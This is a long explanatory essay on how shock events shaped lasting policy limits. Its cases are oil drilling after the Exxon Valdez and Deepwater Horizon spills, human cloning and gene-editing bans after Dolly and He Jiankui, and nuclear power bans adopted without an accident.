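- **Double hulls.** New tankers in American waters need a second hull, so that a rock that pierces the outer one doesn't necessarily reach the oil. Older single-hulled ships had to leave service in stages, most of them by 2010.

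The double-hull rule phases out single-hull tankers, not oil shipping itself. Even this limit was contentious. Several months after the spill, environmentalists lost a Senate vote on double hulls by 51 to 48, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Oil Tanker Double Hulls* (1989). A ban on tankers was not a realistic option, because the port of Valdez alone handled about a quarter of American oil production.

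Spills from tankers and barges fell sharply in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service thinks the threat of liability was probably a significant cause, along with the roughly $3 billion that the *Exxon Valdez* spill had cost in clean-up and environmental damage. Double hulls can't explain much of the early fall, since many single-hulled ships were still sailing. Tanker spills had also been declining worldwide since the 1970s, so some of the improvement would probably have come without the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

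The Act has lasted because it requires little that the industry is unwilling to do. Oil companies supported it when it passed, and once shipowners had paid for double hulls, they had no reason to want to compete with cheaper single-hulled ships again.

### The Arctic refuge

The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge covers about 78,000 square kilometres of north-eastern Alaska. The dispute over drilling concerns its coastal plain, about 8 per cent of the refuge, where caribou calve and geologists expect to find several billion barrels of oil. A 1980 law prohibited oil development anywhere in the refuge unless Congress authorised it, so this limit had been in place for more than eight years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

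The Interior Department had recommended drilling in the coastal plain of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR) in 1987, and in March 1989 the Senate energy committee approved a bill to lease the plain. The Exxon Valdez struck the reef less than ten days later. In KALW's radio report *For 30 Years, a Political Battle Over Oil and ANWR* (2005), Roger Herrera, a former British Petroleum employee who had lobbied for drilling, said that support had been growing but "came to a crashing end". Stan Senner, an environmentalist who had lobbied against it, agreed that the spill had destroyed the bill's momentum. Both men were speaking 16 years later, but the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington ANWR Leasing Terms* (1991) had already reported that the bill "fell victim" to the spill.

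Supporters of drilling thought this was unfair. In *Don't Shut Alaska's Oil Spigot* (Los Angeles Times, April 1989), a senator wrote that there was "no logical connection" between a shipping accident and drilling on land, though he accepted that politicians had to deal with perceptions. But the two were connected, because oil from the refuge would have flowed through the same pipeline to the same port and then left by tanker. However, the senator expected production from the older Alaskan fields to fall, so new wells might only have kept the number of tankers from shrinking.

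The bill might not have become law even without the spill. It still had to pass the full Senate and a House under Democratic control, and neither chamber had held a floor vote on the refuge since 1980. But the spill clearly ended the best chance that supporters had had up to then.

They soon got another, because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and oil prices jumped. The Senate energy committee approved leasing again in May 1991, by 11 votes to 8. In November opponents used a filibuster, the practice of talking indefinitely to prevent a vote. Fifty senators voted to end it and 44 voted against, short of the 60 votes needed.

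The later votes described in the Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge (ANWR)* (2020) suggest that the ban survived because opponents of drilling could block bills at several stages of lawmaking, not because of the memory of the spill. Supporters of drilling often had a majority. In 1995, six years after the accident, both chambers passed a budget that would have opened the refuge, but President Bill Clinton vetoed it. In 2005 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to keep a drilling provision in another budget bill, but about two dozen moderate Republicans in the House objected, and a later attempt that year failed because of a filibuster.

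The ban on drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge ended in December 2017, when Republicans held both chambers of Congress and the presidency. They put a leasing programme for the refuge into a tax law that opponents could not filibuster. There was no energy crisis. Oil cost about 60 dollars a barrel, and the ban had remained in place in 2008, when the price peaked at more than twice that.

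### The coastal waters

The limits on offshore drilling also predated the spill. Since 1981 Congress had used its yearly spending bills to bar the government from leasing parts of the seabed, at first off California. In February 1989, a month before the accident, Bush postponed three disputed lease sales off California and Florida and appointed a task force to study them.

The spill greatly widened these limits. In July 1989 the Senate approved a one-year ban on coastal drilling covering about 34 million hectares, including waters off California, Florida, Alaska and six mid-Atlantic states. The House had already passed a nearly identical ban by 374 votes to 49. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Passes Ban on Most Coastal Drilling*, administration officials admitted that support for offshore exploration had crumbled after the spill and that they had given up trying to block the House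 measure.

During the Senate debate, James McClure of Idaho, who supported drilling, pointed out that tankers caused about 95 per cent of oil spills. He proposed that any coast closed to drilling should also be closed to oil tankers. He was trying to sabotage the ban, and the Senate rejected his amendment by 72 votes to 27. But his argument showed how oddly Congress had responded to a tanker spill, by banning drilling in places where companies had mostly not started while tankers kept sailing. Senators from coastal states could give up future wells without losing much immediately, but they could not give up the tankers that supplied their ports.

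On 26 June 1990 Bush went further than the yearly bans and ruled out leasing until after 2000 in most waters off California and in areas off Oregon, Washington, New England and south-western Florida. The task force was set up before the spill, so Bush might have protected some of these areas anyway, but the spill probably made the withdrawal larger and longer. In 1998 Clinton extended it until 2012.

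The opposing shock came in 2008, when oil rose above 145 dollars a barrel and American petrol above four dollars a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted his father's withdrawal on 14 July. The Democrats who led Congress had defended the yearly ban for decades, but with an election approaching they let it lapse at the end of September.

In May 2008, with oil prices already at record levels, the Senate voted 56 to 42 against opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. The refuge stayed closed and the coasts did not, although the public was paying the same prices. The refuge's greater fame may have helped, but the legal difference was probably more important. A president could end the offshore withdrawal alone, and the yearly offshore ban lapsed unless Congress renewed it, whereas the refuge ban stayed in force until Congress voted to change it.

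### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The well leaked for almost three months. A federal court later found that about 500 million litres of oil had entered the sea, twelve times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Drilling had caused this disaster, so the case for limiting drilling was far more direct than after the tanker spill in 1989.

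President Barack Obama announced plans to open new waters to oil exploration three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Valdez and the safety of oil exploration* (2010). He halted new drilling within days of the explosion, and in late May his administration suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June after companies sued. Officials issued a new one in July and lifted it on 12 October.

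Congress did less after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill than it had after the *Exxon Valdez*. The Oil Pollution Act had capped an offshore operator's liability for damages, other than clean-up costs, at 75 million dollars. BP agreed to pay more, but bills to remove the cap failed. The cap has since risen only with inflation, to about 168 million dollars.

Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, asked people who had worked on the 1990 law why Congress was struggling. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought that the Gulf spill had produced fewer striking pictures and that the public was less alarmed. This is doubtful, because a seabed camera showed the leak live for weeks and Gallup polls recorded a sharp change of opinion. In March 2010 more Americans gave priority to energy production than to the environment, by 50 per cent to 43, but by late May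 the environment led by 55 to 39. Energy was ahead again by March 2011.

Other explanations in Mulkern's article are stronger. Oil was much cheaper in 1989, even after adjusting for inflation, so limits on production seemed less costly. The parties were less polarised, and Bush wanted an environmental record to run on. Jones's committee also had a bill it had been revising since 1975, whereas the sponsors of the 2010 bills had to settle their disagreements in the few months before an election.

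In December 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, President Obama's administration dropped its plans for leasing in the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf of Mexico, and it offered no Atlantic leases for the rest of his presidency. The spill therefore led to a suspension of less than five months where companies were already drilling and to a much longer pause where they weren't. At the time, the Gulf produced more than a quarter of American crude oil. Louisiana's politicians, including Democrats, fought the suspension because local jobs depended on the rigs, whereas Virginia had no offshore rig jobs to lose.

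### Refuge and offshore drilling in 2026

By late 2026 the federal government was promoting drilling in both places, but companies had shown little interest in the refuge. In June the government offered nearly 690,000 acres there and awarded five leases for $3.74 million, according to Mishra (2026) in *BLM auction in Arctic refuge yields five oil and gas leases*. The only bidders were Alaska's state development authority and a small company, Hex Energy, according to World Oil's *Only two bidders participate in Arctic Refuge oil lease sale* (2026). A sale in January 2025 had attracted no bids. Decades of legal and political conflict have probably made the refuge look like a poor investment, so the dispute may still be limiting drilling there even though the ban has ended.

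A 2025 law requires 30 offshore lease sales in the Gulf by 2040. The third, in August 2026, drew $82.7 million in high bids for about 0.4 per cent of the area on offer. According to Bikales (2026), in *Interior raises $82.7M in Gulf oil and gas lease sale*, it was apparently the second-weakest Gulf sale since at least 2013, even though a war with Iran had recently pushed oil to its highest price in four years. MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) notes that offshore wells take longer and cost more to start than onshore shale wells.

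The same article reports that the administration has merged the agency that leases the seabed with the one that enforces safety there, ending a separation that lasted about 15 years. Obama's government had split those jobs after *Deepwater Horizon* because a single agency had been promoting the industry it was supposed to inspect.

In November 2025, the federal government proposed six new lease sales off California, which would be the first there since 1984. Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas* describes a meeting in August 2026 at which a member of Congress, local officials and business leaders restated their opposition. The state government also opposes new drilling and controls the waters closest to shore, which a pipeline from any new platform would have to cross.

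## Dolly the sheep and the bans on human cloning

The bans on human cloning followed an experiment in which nothing went wrong, unlike the limits on nuclear power and oil, which governments imposed after reactors melted down and tankers ran aground. In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a healthy lamb, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within a fortnight President Bill Clinton had banned federal funding for cloning people, and over the next decade dozens of countries outlawed human cloning.

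Dolly is therefore a very clear case of a demonstration event. But several governments had outlawed human cloning before she was born, one of them twelve years earlier, so it isn't obvious how much she contributed to the bans.

### How the Roslin team made Dolly

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same DNA, but a skin cell only gives rise to more skin. Many biologists suspected that cells permanently lose the ability to form a whole animal as they specialise. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, describe how they tested this:

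1. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, then cut the supply of growth serum for five days so that the cells stopped dividing.
2. They took an unfertilised egg from a ewe of another breed and removed its chromosomes.
3. They used electrical pulses to fuse an udder cell with the emptied egg, which also started the egg developing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. They let the embryo grow for six days inside a sheep's oviduct and then moved it to a surrogate mother.

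This technique, called nuclear transfer, rarely worked. About 434 fusion attempts produced 277 reconstructed embryos, of which 29 developed far enough to transfer. The team put these into 13 ewes, and one became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly in July 1996. The researchers also cloned sheep from embryonic and fetal cells. Across all three cell types, including the adult cells used for Dolly, 62 per cent of the fetuses they detected died before birth, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating.

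The Dolly paper proposes copying prize livestock and altering their genes, and doesn't discuss cloning people. Others thought of people at once, because humans are also mammals and fertility clinics already knew how to handle eggs and transfer embryos. It also mattered a great deal that Dolly was cloned from an adult cell. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) points out that the same group had cloned sheep from embryonic cells a year earlier. That work got some heated press coverage, but nothing like the political reaction of 1997. Cloning an adult means choosing a known person to copy, which novels and films had taught the public to fear, whereas cloning an embryo produces a twin of somebody who doesn't exist yet.

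A ban on human cloning also required people to give up very little. No clinic was cloning babies and almost nobody wanted one to, so politicians could oppose cloning without making an enemy of any industry. Germany, by contrast, had to replace the electricity from the reactors it closed.

### Laws older than Dolly

The birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in England in 1978, led legislators to consider what else laboratories might do with embryos. The Australian state of Victoria, an early centre of IVF, passed a law in 1984 that prohibited cloning, among other procedures. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or a person, living or dead. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws in thirty countries, lists another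 such law, passed in Iceland in late May 1996, about five weeks before Dolly's birth.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, also from 1990, came close to banning human cloning by the method that produced Dolly. It prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, which was how its drafters expected anyone to attempt cloning, but the Roslin team had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. The Act also defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which Dolly's method does not involve. German lawyers argued about a similar problem, since Germany's Act also mostly describes embryos as fertilised eggs.

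So these legislators had anticipated the danger but not the technique.

### The first year

Clinton asked his National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report within 90 days, and on 4 March 1997 he barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off. Much of the funding ban was already policy, because Congress had forbidden the health department since 1996 to fund research that created or destroyed human embryos. Clinton's order extended the restriction to other agencies and to embryos meant for a pregnancy.

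In June the commission concluded that trying to create a child by nuclear transfer would be morally unacceptable at that time. Its members disagreed about the deeper objections, such as whether a clone would suffer from living in the shadow of the original, but agreed the method was too dangerous for the child. They recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, presumably because the safety argument could weaken as the technique improved.

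The Council of Europe, then an organisation of some 40 states, moved faster than Congress. It had just finished a convention on human rights and biomedicine, which opened for signature in April 1997 and did not mention cloning. The drafters added a protocol, which opened for signature in January 1998. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, it prohibits any attempt to produce a person who is a genetic copy of someone else, alive or dead. The Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue* (2004) reports that the preamble cites, as the reason for the protocol, scientific developments in the cloning of mammals, particularly through embryo splitting and nuclear transfer.

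The protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Britain and Germany have not signed the underlying convention. Britain found its rules on embryo research too strict, while Germany stayed out largely because it found some safeguards too weak.

### Why the United States has no federal ban

Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning babies, but a ban was hard to agree on because the first steps are the same whether a scientist wants a baby or cells for research. In November 1998 researchers in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. It seemed possible that doctors would one day clone an embryo from a patient and harvest cells that the patient's body would not reject. Opponents of abortion regarded such an embryo as a human life and wanted to ban its creation. They objected that a law against reproductive cloning alone would in effect require scientists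 to destroy every cloned embryo. Patient groups, universities and biotechnology companies would accept a ban on cloning babies but not on cloning embryos for research.

The dispute was already blocking bills before the stem cell discovery. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced plans to open a cloning clinic, and Republican senators rushed to the floor a bill that would have banned using nuclear transfer to create any human embryo. In February only 42 senators voted to end debate, 18 short of the 60 needed. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban in 2001 (265 to 162) and again in 2003 (241 to 155), but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone.

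Both camps preferred no law to the other side's law. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills in much the same way until the *Exxon Valdez* spill made delay embarrassing. Nothing comparable has happened with cloning, because no cloned child has been born and members of Congress have faced no consequences for failing to agree.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted instead, writing in 1998 to the committees that review research at universities and hospitals. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the FDA asserted that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The New Atlantis, a journal critical of cloning, notes that no further action followed. The FDA's authority to require this permission is still uncertain because nobody has tested it in court. About fifteen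 states have their own cloning laws, starting with California in 1997.

### Britain's emergency and the United Nations vote

A lawsuit exposed the flaw in the British Act. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed abortion and embryo research, argued that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the 1990 Act, so the government had no power to license research on one. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. The ruling also meant that nobody could legally stop a clinic from implanting a cloned embryo, and Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had promised to clone a baby, reportedly talked of coming to Britain. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation punishable by up to ten years in prison.

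The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling the following January, so the legal gap that Parliament had hurried to close had not existed. The government had already promised a ban. The apparent gap explains the speed of the Act much better than Dolly does, because the public had known about her for almost five years by then.

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries insisted that it cover cloning for research as well, and the 191 governments deadlocked over the same question as the Americans had. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. The negotiators then gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms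 of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

That clause can mean that all cloning is incompatible with human dignity, or that states need only ban the kinds that are incompatible with it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, concedes that the wording allowed very different interpretations. *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, by C-Fam, a group that campaigned for the declaration, treats it as a total ban. By adding six countries that missed the vote, it counts 90 supporters, still less than half the UN's membership. In Europe, by the same account, 14 countries voted for the declaration and 17 against. Later attempts to interest UNESCO's members in a binding convention failed.

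### What Dolly added

Dolly can't have led to the laws of Victoria, Germany or Iceland, which came before her. The evidence for her influence is strongest for the European protocol. The convention had no provision on cloning, but the drafters added one within months and gave the cloning of mammals as the reason. Dolly also contributed indirectly to the British Act, because the Roslin method made the old definition doubtful.

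Most national laws are harder to attribute to Dolly. Among the countries in *Variations and voids*, Finland and Israel legislated in 1999, Greece in 2002, Italy and South Korea in 2003 and France in 2004. Several of these laws deal with fertility treatment or medical research in general, and the governments would probably have written them anyway, as Germany and Iceland had before Dolly. Dolly is probably the reason each included a clause on cloning, and perhaps brought some of them forward by a few years. Unlike an accident, a demonstration event is also likely to happen soon even if the first team fails. If the Roslin team had failed, another laboratory would probably have cloned a mammal from an adult cell before long, whereas without Chernobyl there might have been no reactor disaster on that scale for decades.

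Most accounts since about 2018 put the number of countries that ban human cloning at around 70, up from roughly 50 in a 2007 United Nations University report. The total depends on whether one counts guidelines, and whether one counts laws that cover cloning only by implication. India, for instance, has guidelines against reproductive cloning but had no statute when *Variations and voids* appeared.

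The bans on cloning babies have been very stable, even where the rules on research have changed. Australia banned cloning for both reproduction and research in 2002. Four years later it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research and destroy them within fourteen days, but kept the ban on cloning for reproduction, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. These bans don't seem to depend on Dolly herself. In Gallup polls taken regularly since 2001, about four in five Americans or more have called human cloning morally wrong each time, including many who must be too young to remember her.

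### Why nobody has cloned a person

In the early 2000s, estimates of when the first human clone might be born ranged from immediately to ten years away, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that a clone had been born, but never produced the child or any evidence. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, finds it odd that no one has announced a serious attempt since scientists proved in 2013 that they could clone human embryos. The lack of announced attempts, even though many countries have never banned human cloning and anyone determined to try could go to one of them, is the best evidence that law is not the main obstacle.

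The failure rate is a more obvious obstacle to human cloning. A round of IVF typically yields ten to twenty eggs, so repeating the Dolly experiment in humans would take eggs from 20 to 40 rounds, plus 13 surrogate mothers, for one birth.

Primates were even harder to clone, but in January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported two healthy cloned macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. They had treated the embryos with chemicals that help reactivate silenced genes. Using cells from an aborted fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and the two surviving infants. They also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from adult monkeys to 42 surrogates. This led to 22 pregnancies and two live births, but both infants died within about a day. Mu-ming Poo, one of the researchers, said that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, had fallen, though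 he saw no reason to clone a person.

The macaques are evidence that cloning a human is biologically possible. But they also show that success is still rare, especially with adult cells, the only kind that would be useful for copying a living or dead adult. The same institute reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey in 2024, again from fetal cells, and it was the only survivor from 113 embryos.

High failure rates do not stop people by themselves, though. South Korean scientists transferred 1,095 embryos to 123 dogs to produce the first cloned dog in 2005, and owners can now have a pet cloned for about $50,000. People accept lost pregnancies and dead newborns in dogs but not in humans, and that moral difference makes a poor success rate a barrier to human cloning. The law expresses and enforces this moral judgment, since most doctors with the necessary skill work in countries where an attempt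 would end their careers. Demand is also weak, because infertile couples have other ways to have a child and few people want a genetic copy of themselves badly enough to go abroad for one. It is hard to say how well the bans would hold if cloning became safe, because nobody has yet had much reason to break them.

### He Jiankui

Scientists did break the rules on gene editing. CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, uses a guide molecule to find a particular stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. Editing a patient's blood or liver cells affects only that patient, but later generations can inherit edits made to an embryo, because these change nearly every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm.

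In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born the next year. Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the “CRISPR Babies”*, report that scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment as unnecessary, since drugs can already control the infection.

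China's ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cells had prohibited this since 2003, but the penalties were mild and, as Wang and colleagues put it, "enforcement was lax". Chinese criminal law had no offence that fitted, so the court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

The difference from cloning is partly legal, but technique matters at least as much. He Jiankui needed only a handful of couples and an injection into each fertilised egg, and most of the rest was ordinary IVF. If cloning a baby had been that easy, someone would quite possibly have done it too.

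China then changed its law thoroughly in 2020. A new civil code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, morality and the public interest. A biosecurity law allows fines of up to ten million yuan, or twenty times the illegal income, and lifetime bans from research. In December, an amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Gene-edited babies thus led China to bring human cloning into its criminal law, almost 24 years after Dolly and nearly three years after its own scientists had cloned macaques.

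The scandal very probably led to the criminal offence. Its role in the biosecurity law is less certain, because Wang and colleagues say COVID-19 sped up that law. Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024) reports a later guideline that rules out all clinical research on heritable editing. Zhang (2024), in *China’s ethics guidelines*, counts it as at least the fourth national version of the ban. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, still finds the law vague and hard to enforce.

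Li also surveyed 1,080 people in China and found that few remembered the case. Only 12 per cent of those with a high school education or less had heard of it, compared with 44 per cent of those with a master's degree or more. More than half the sample had a university degree, far above the national share, so awareness is probably lower in the country as a whole. The law therefore hardly depends on public memory seven years after the event that produced it.

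Elsewhere, He Jiankui's experiment changed less, because many limits already existed. The European convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes to the genome. In the United States, a clause in the yearly spending law forbids the FDA to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress first passed the clause in December 2015, some months after Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos, which were not viable. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft in May 2019, but the full committee put it back a few weeks later, when the scandal over He's experiment was still recent.

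### The dispute over heritable editing since 2025

In May 2025 three professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes enforcing it by strengthening national bans, denying academic and financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricting access to equipment and materials. The societies' members develop or sell treatments that edit patients' cells, and they worry that a scandal over edited babies would discredit the whole field. Unlike with cloning, an industry has its own reasons to support the ban, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

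Companies in another industry, however, want to create gene-edited babies. NPR (2025) reported in August that a company called Manhattan Project was the first to announce such plans publicly. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two others, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. The societies repeated their call in November 2025 in response to such efforts, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Manhattan Project, by then renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within the law. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has suggested running trials in adults in a lightly regulated zone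 in Honduras.

The medical case for editing embryos is narrow. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use IVF and pick an embryo without the disease. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples whose embryos would all inherit one of 19 single-gene disorders. Some entrepreneurs accept this and conclude that the real purpose of editing is enhancement. Max Berry, a founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on so many genes that editing may not achieve this, but people could pay to try anyway, and few people have ever wanted a clone enough to do that.

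The science has also advanced. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* says the team found no large deletions or chromosomal damage. But most embryos were mosaics, with different edits in different cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could not be sure what the rest contained. The researchers call clinical use premature.

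In the same article, Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, observes that some people now treat He's twins as evidence that embryo editing is safe, because the girls were born and no problems have been reported. This is poor evidence, since the public knows almost nothing about their health, but it lets advocates of editing cite the same event as their opponents. Early advocates of cloning had hoped that opposition would weaken once a cloned baby existed. In China, opposition to embryo editing instead grew after the edited babies were born, at least for the first few years.

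Public opinion offers less protection against gene-edited babies than against cloning. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, although majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics is trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Manhattan Genomics had campaigned to revise the American restriction, which opponents of gene-edited babies must defend every year. Congress could end the restriction without voting for gene-edited babies, by leaving the clause out of one spending bill, which is how the yearly ban on offshore drilling lapsed in 2008.

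## Nuclear power bans adopted without an accident

Several governments have restricted nuclear power without a shock to react to, even a harmless one like the cloning of Dolly the sheep. California stopped approving new reactors in 1976 and Austria outlawed nuclear electricity in 1978, both before Three Mile Island. Denmark ruled it out in March 1985, thirteen months before Chernobyl. Australia prohibited it in 1998, twelve years after Chernobyl. If these bans have lasted as well as those that followed accidents, then disasters matter less to how long a restraint lasts than people tend to assume.

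### Austria's finished power station

Austria's parliament voted unanimously in the 1960s to build a nuclear power station. Construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna, and planners expected the 700-megawatt reactor to supply roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Opposition started small. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, a text from Haus der Geschichte Österreich, Austria's museum of contemporary history, describes an early protest march by eight people. The movement grew after 1976, when the government launched a campaign to teach the public about nuclear power, which gave critics a national debate to join.

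The plant was complete and had all its permits by June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, decided to hold a referendum. According to *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, a history by the Salzburg anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument for opening the plant was that Austria could not waste the money already spent on it.

Party rivalry produced much of the opposition that an accident might have produced. The conservative People's Party supported the plant until 1977, then turned against it. During the campaign Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, and Haus der Geschichte Österreich notes that this made People's Party members particularly active against the plant. People with no strong view about reactors could now vote against the plant to try to remove the chancellor. Some Social Democrats also opposed the plant, as did the tabloid *Kronen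 Zeitung*.

On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of voters rejected opening Zwentendorf, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. In the western province of Vorarlberg, where people had already fought a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, about 85 per cent voted no. Parliament treated the result as final. On 15 December it unanimously banned nuclear power, according to Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*.

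Many politicians believed that voters had rejected Kreisky rather than the reactor, and PLAGE argues that this belief encouraged them to plan a second vote. The belief may be partly right, since almost anything could have decided such a close vote. But Kreisky stayed in office, and his party increased its majority in the election six months later.

The reactor at Three Mile Island melted down less than five months after Austria's referendum. If Kreisky had scheduled the vote for the following spring, people would very likely attribute the ban to the American accident. Some bans that did follow accidents may have been attributed to them only because of the timing.

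### California's waste condition

California's legislature adopted its ban in response to Proposition 15, a measure that anti-nuclear campaigners had put on the ballot for 8 June 1976. The proposition would have restricted existing plants as well as new ones. Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) links the ban to the state's increasingly powerful environmental movement. Accidents did come up in the debate. In March 1975, a fire had disabled safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but it harmed nobody outside the plant.

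California's moratorium, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), bars the state from approving a new fission plant until its Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated way of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The law exempted four reactors that utilities were already building, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. All four opened in the 1980s, so California, like Sweden, produced more nuclear power after restricting it than before.

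The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, according to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). It challenged California's law up to the US Supreme Court and lost in 1983. The Court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, so a state ban that rested on fear of accidents would have been invalid. It upheld the law because it accepted the state's economic reason, which was that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut early at its customers' expense. The ban would probably have failed in court if the legislature had officially justified it by a disaster.

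California also cannot meet the condition by itself. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a national repository, but Nevada resisted, and the United States still has no permanent disposal site. E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026) quotes a Californian member of Congress complaining in June 2026 that Congress was still avoiding the hard choices. The moratorium has lasted partly because the federal government has failed to solve the waste problem.

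### Denmark's long delay

Danish utilities wanted to build reactors in the 1970s, after the oil crisis showed how heavily the country depended on imported fuel. Meyer (2019), in a history of the Danish dispute, describes how the government accepted calls for a wider debate on energy and funded it. In the summer of 1976, the government, led by the Social Democrats, postponed licensing any plants. The party was divided, and a well-organised movement had helped turn public opinion against the plants. The delay helped opponents, who did not need to win a final vote as long as no plants were being built. Meanwhile, Denmark developed gas fields in the North Sea.

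On 29 March 1985 Denmark's parliament excluded nuclear power from future energy planning. Meyer attributes the decision to shifts within the parties, hostile public opinion and concern about where to put the waste. The decision also came six years after the Three Mile Island accident, and Sweden's Barsebäck plant had been running about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen since 1975. DK Havenergi's *The blue parties will try to lift the ban on nuclear power* (2025) attributes the vote to fears of radioactive disasters and to large protests.

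This decision, which people call a ban, is a cautiously worded parliamentary resolution about planning. In Folketingstidende (1985), the parliamentary record, the environment minister quotes the notes to the resolution, which exclude nuclear power "with the knowledge and technology available today". The minister was speaking a month after the resolution and wanted to keep the sites that planners had reserved for reactors, in case a future majority changed its mind. A speaker who favoured nuclear power had made the same point in Folketingstidende, suggesting that new technology or a greater need for energy might bring the question back. The majority still wanted the sites released, and the government promised to release them by 1 September.

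### Australia's amendment

Australia has never had a nuclear power station. The Australian Energy Council (2023), an industry body, says the government shelved its one serious project in 1971, after the Treasury found that nuclear power would cost far more than coal.

Australia's 1998 ban came out of a bill written for another purpose. John Howard's conservative Coalition government wanted to replace the ageing research reactor at Lucas Heights in Sydney, which made medical isotopes, and its bill created a national regulator for such facilities. The original bill also listed power reactors among the installations the regulator could license. In early December, the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998) recommended removing them from the list, and the government agreed.

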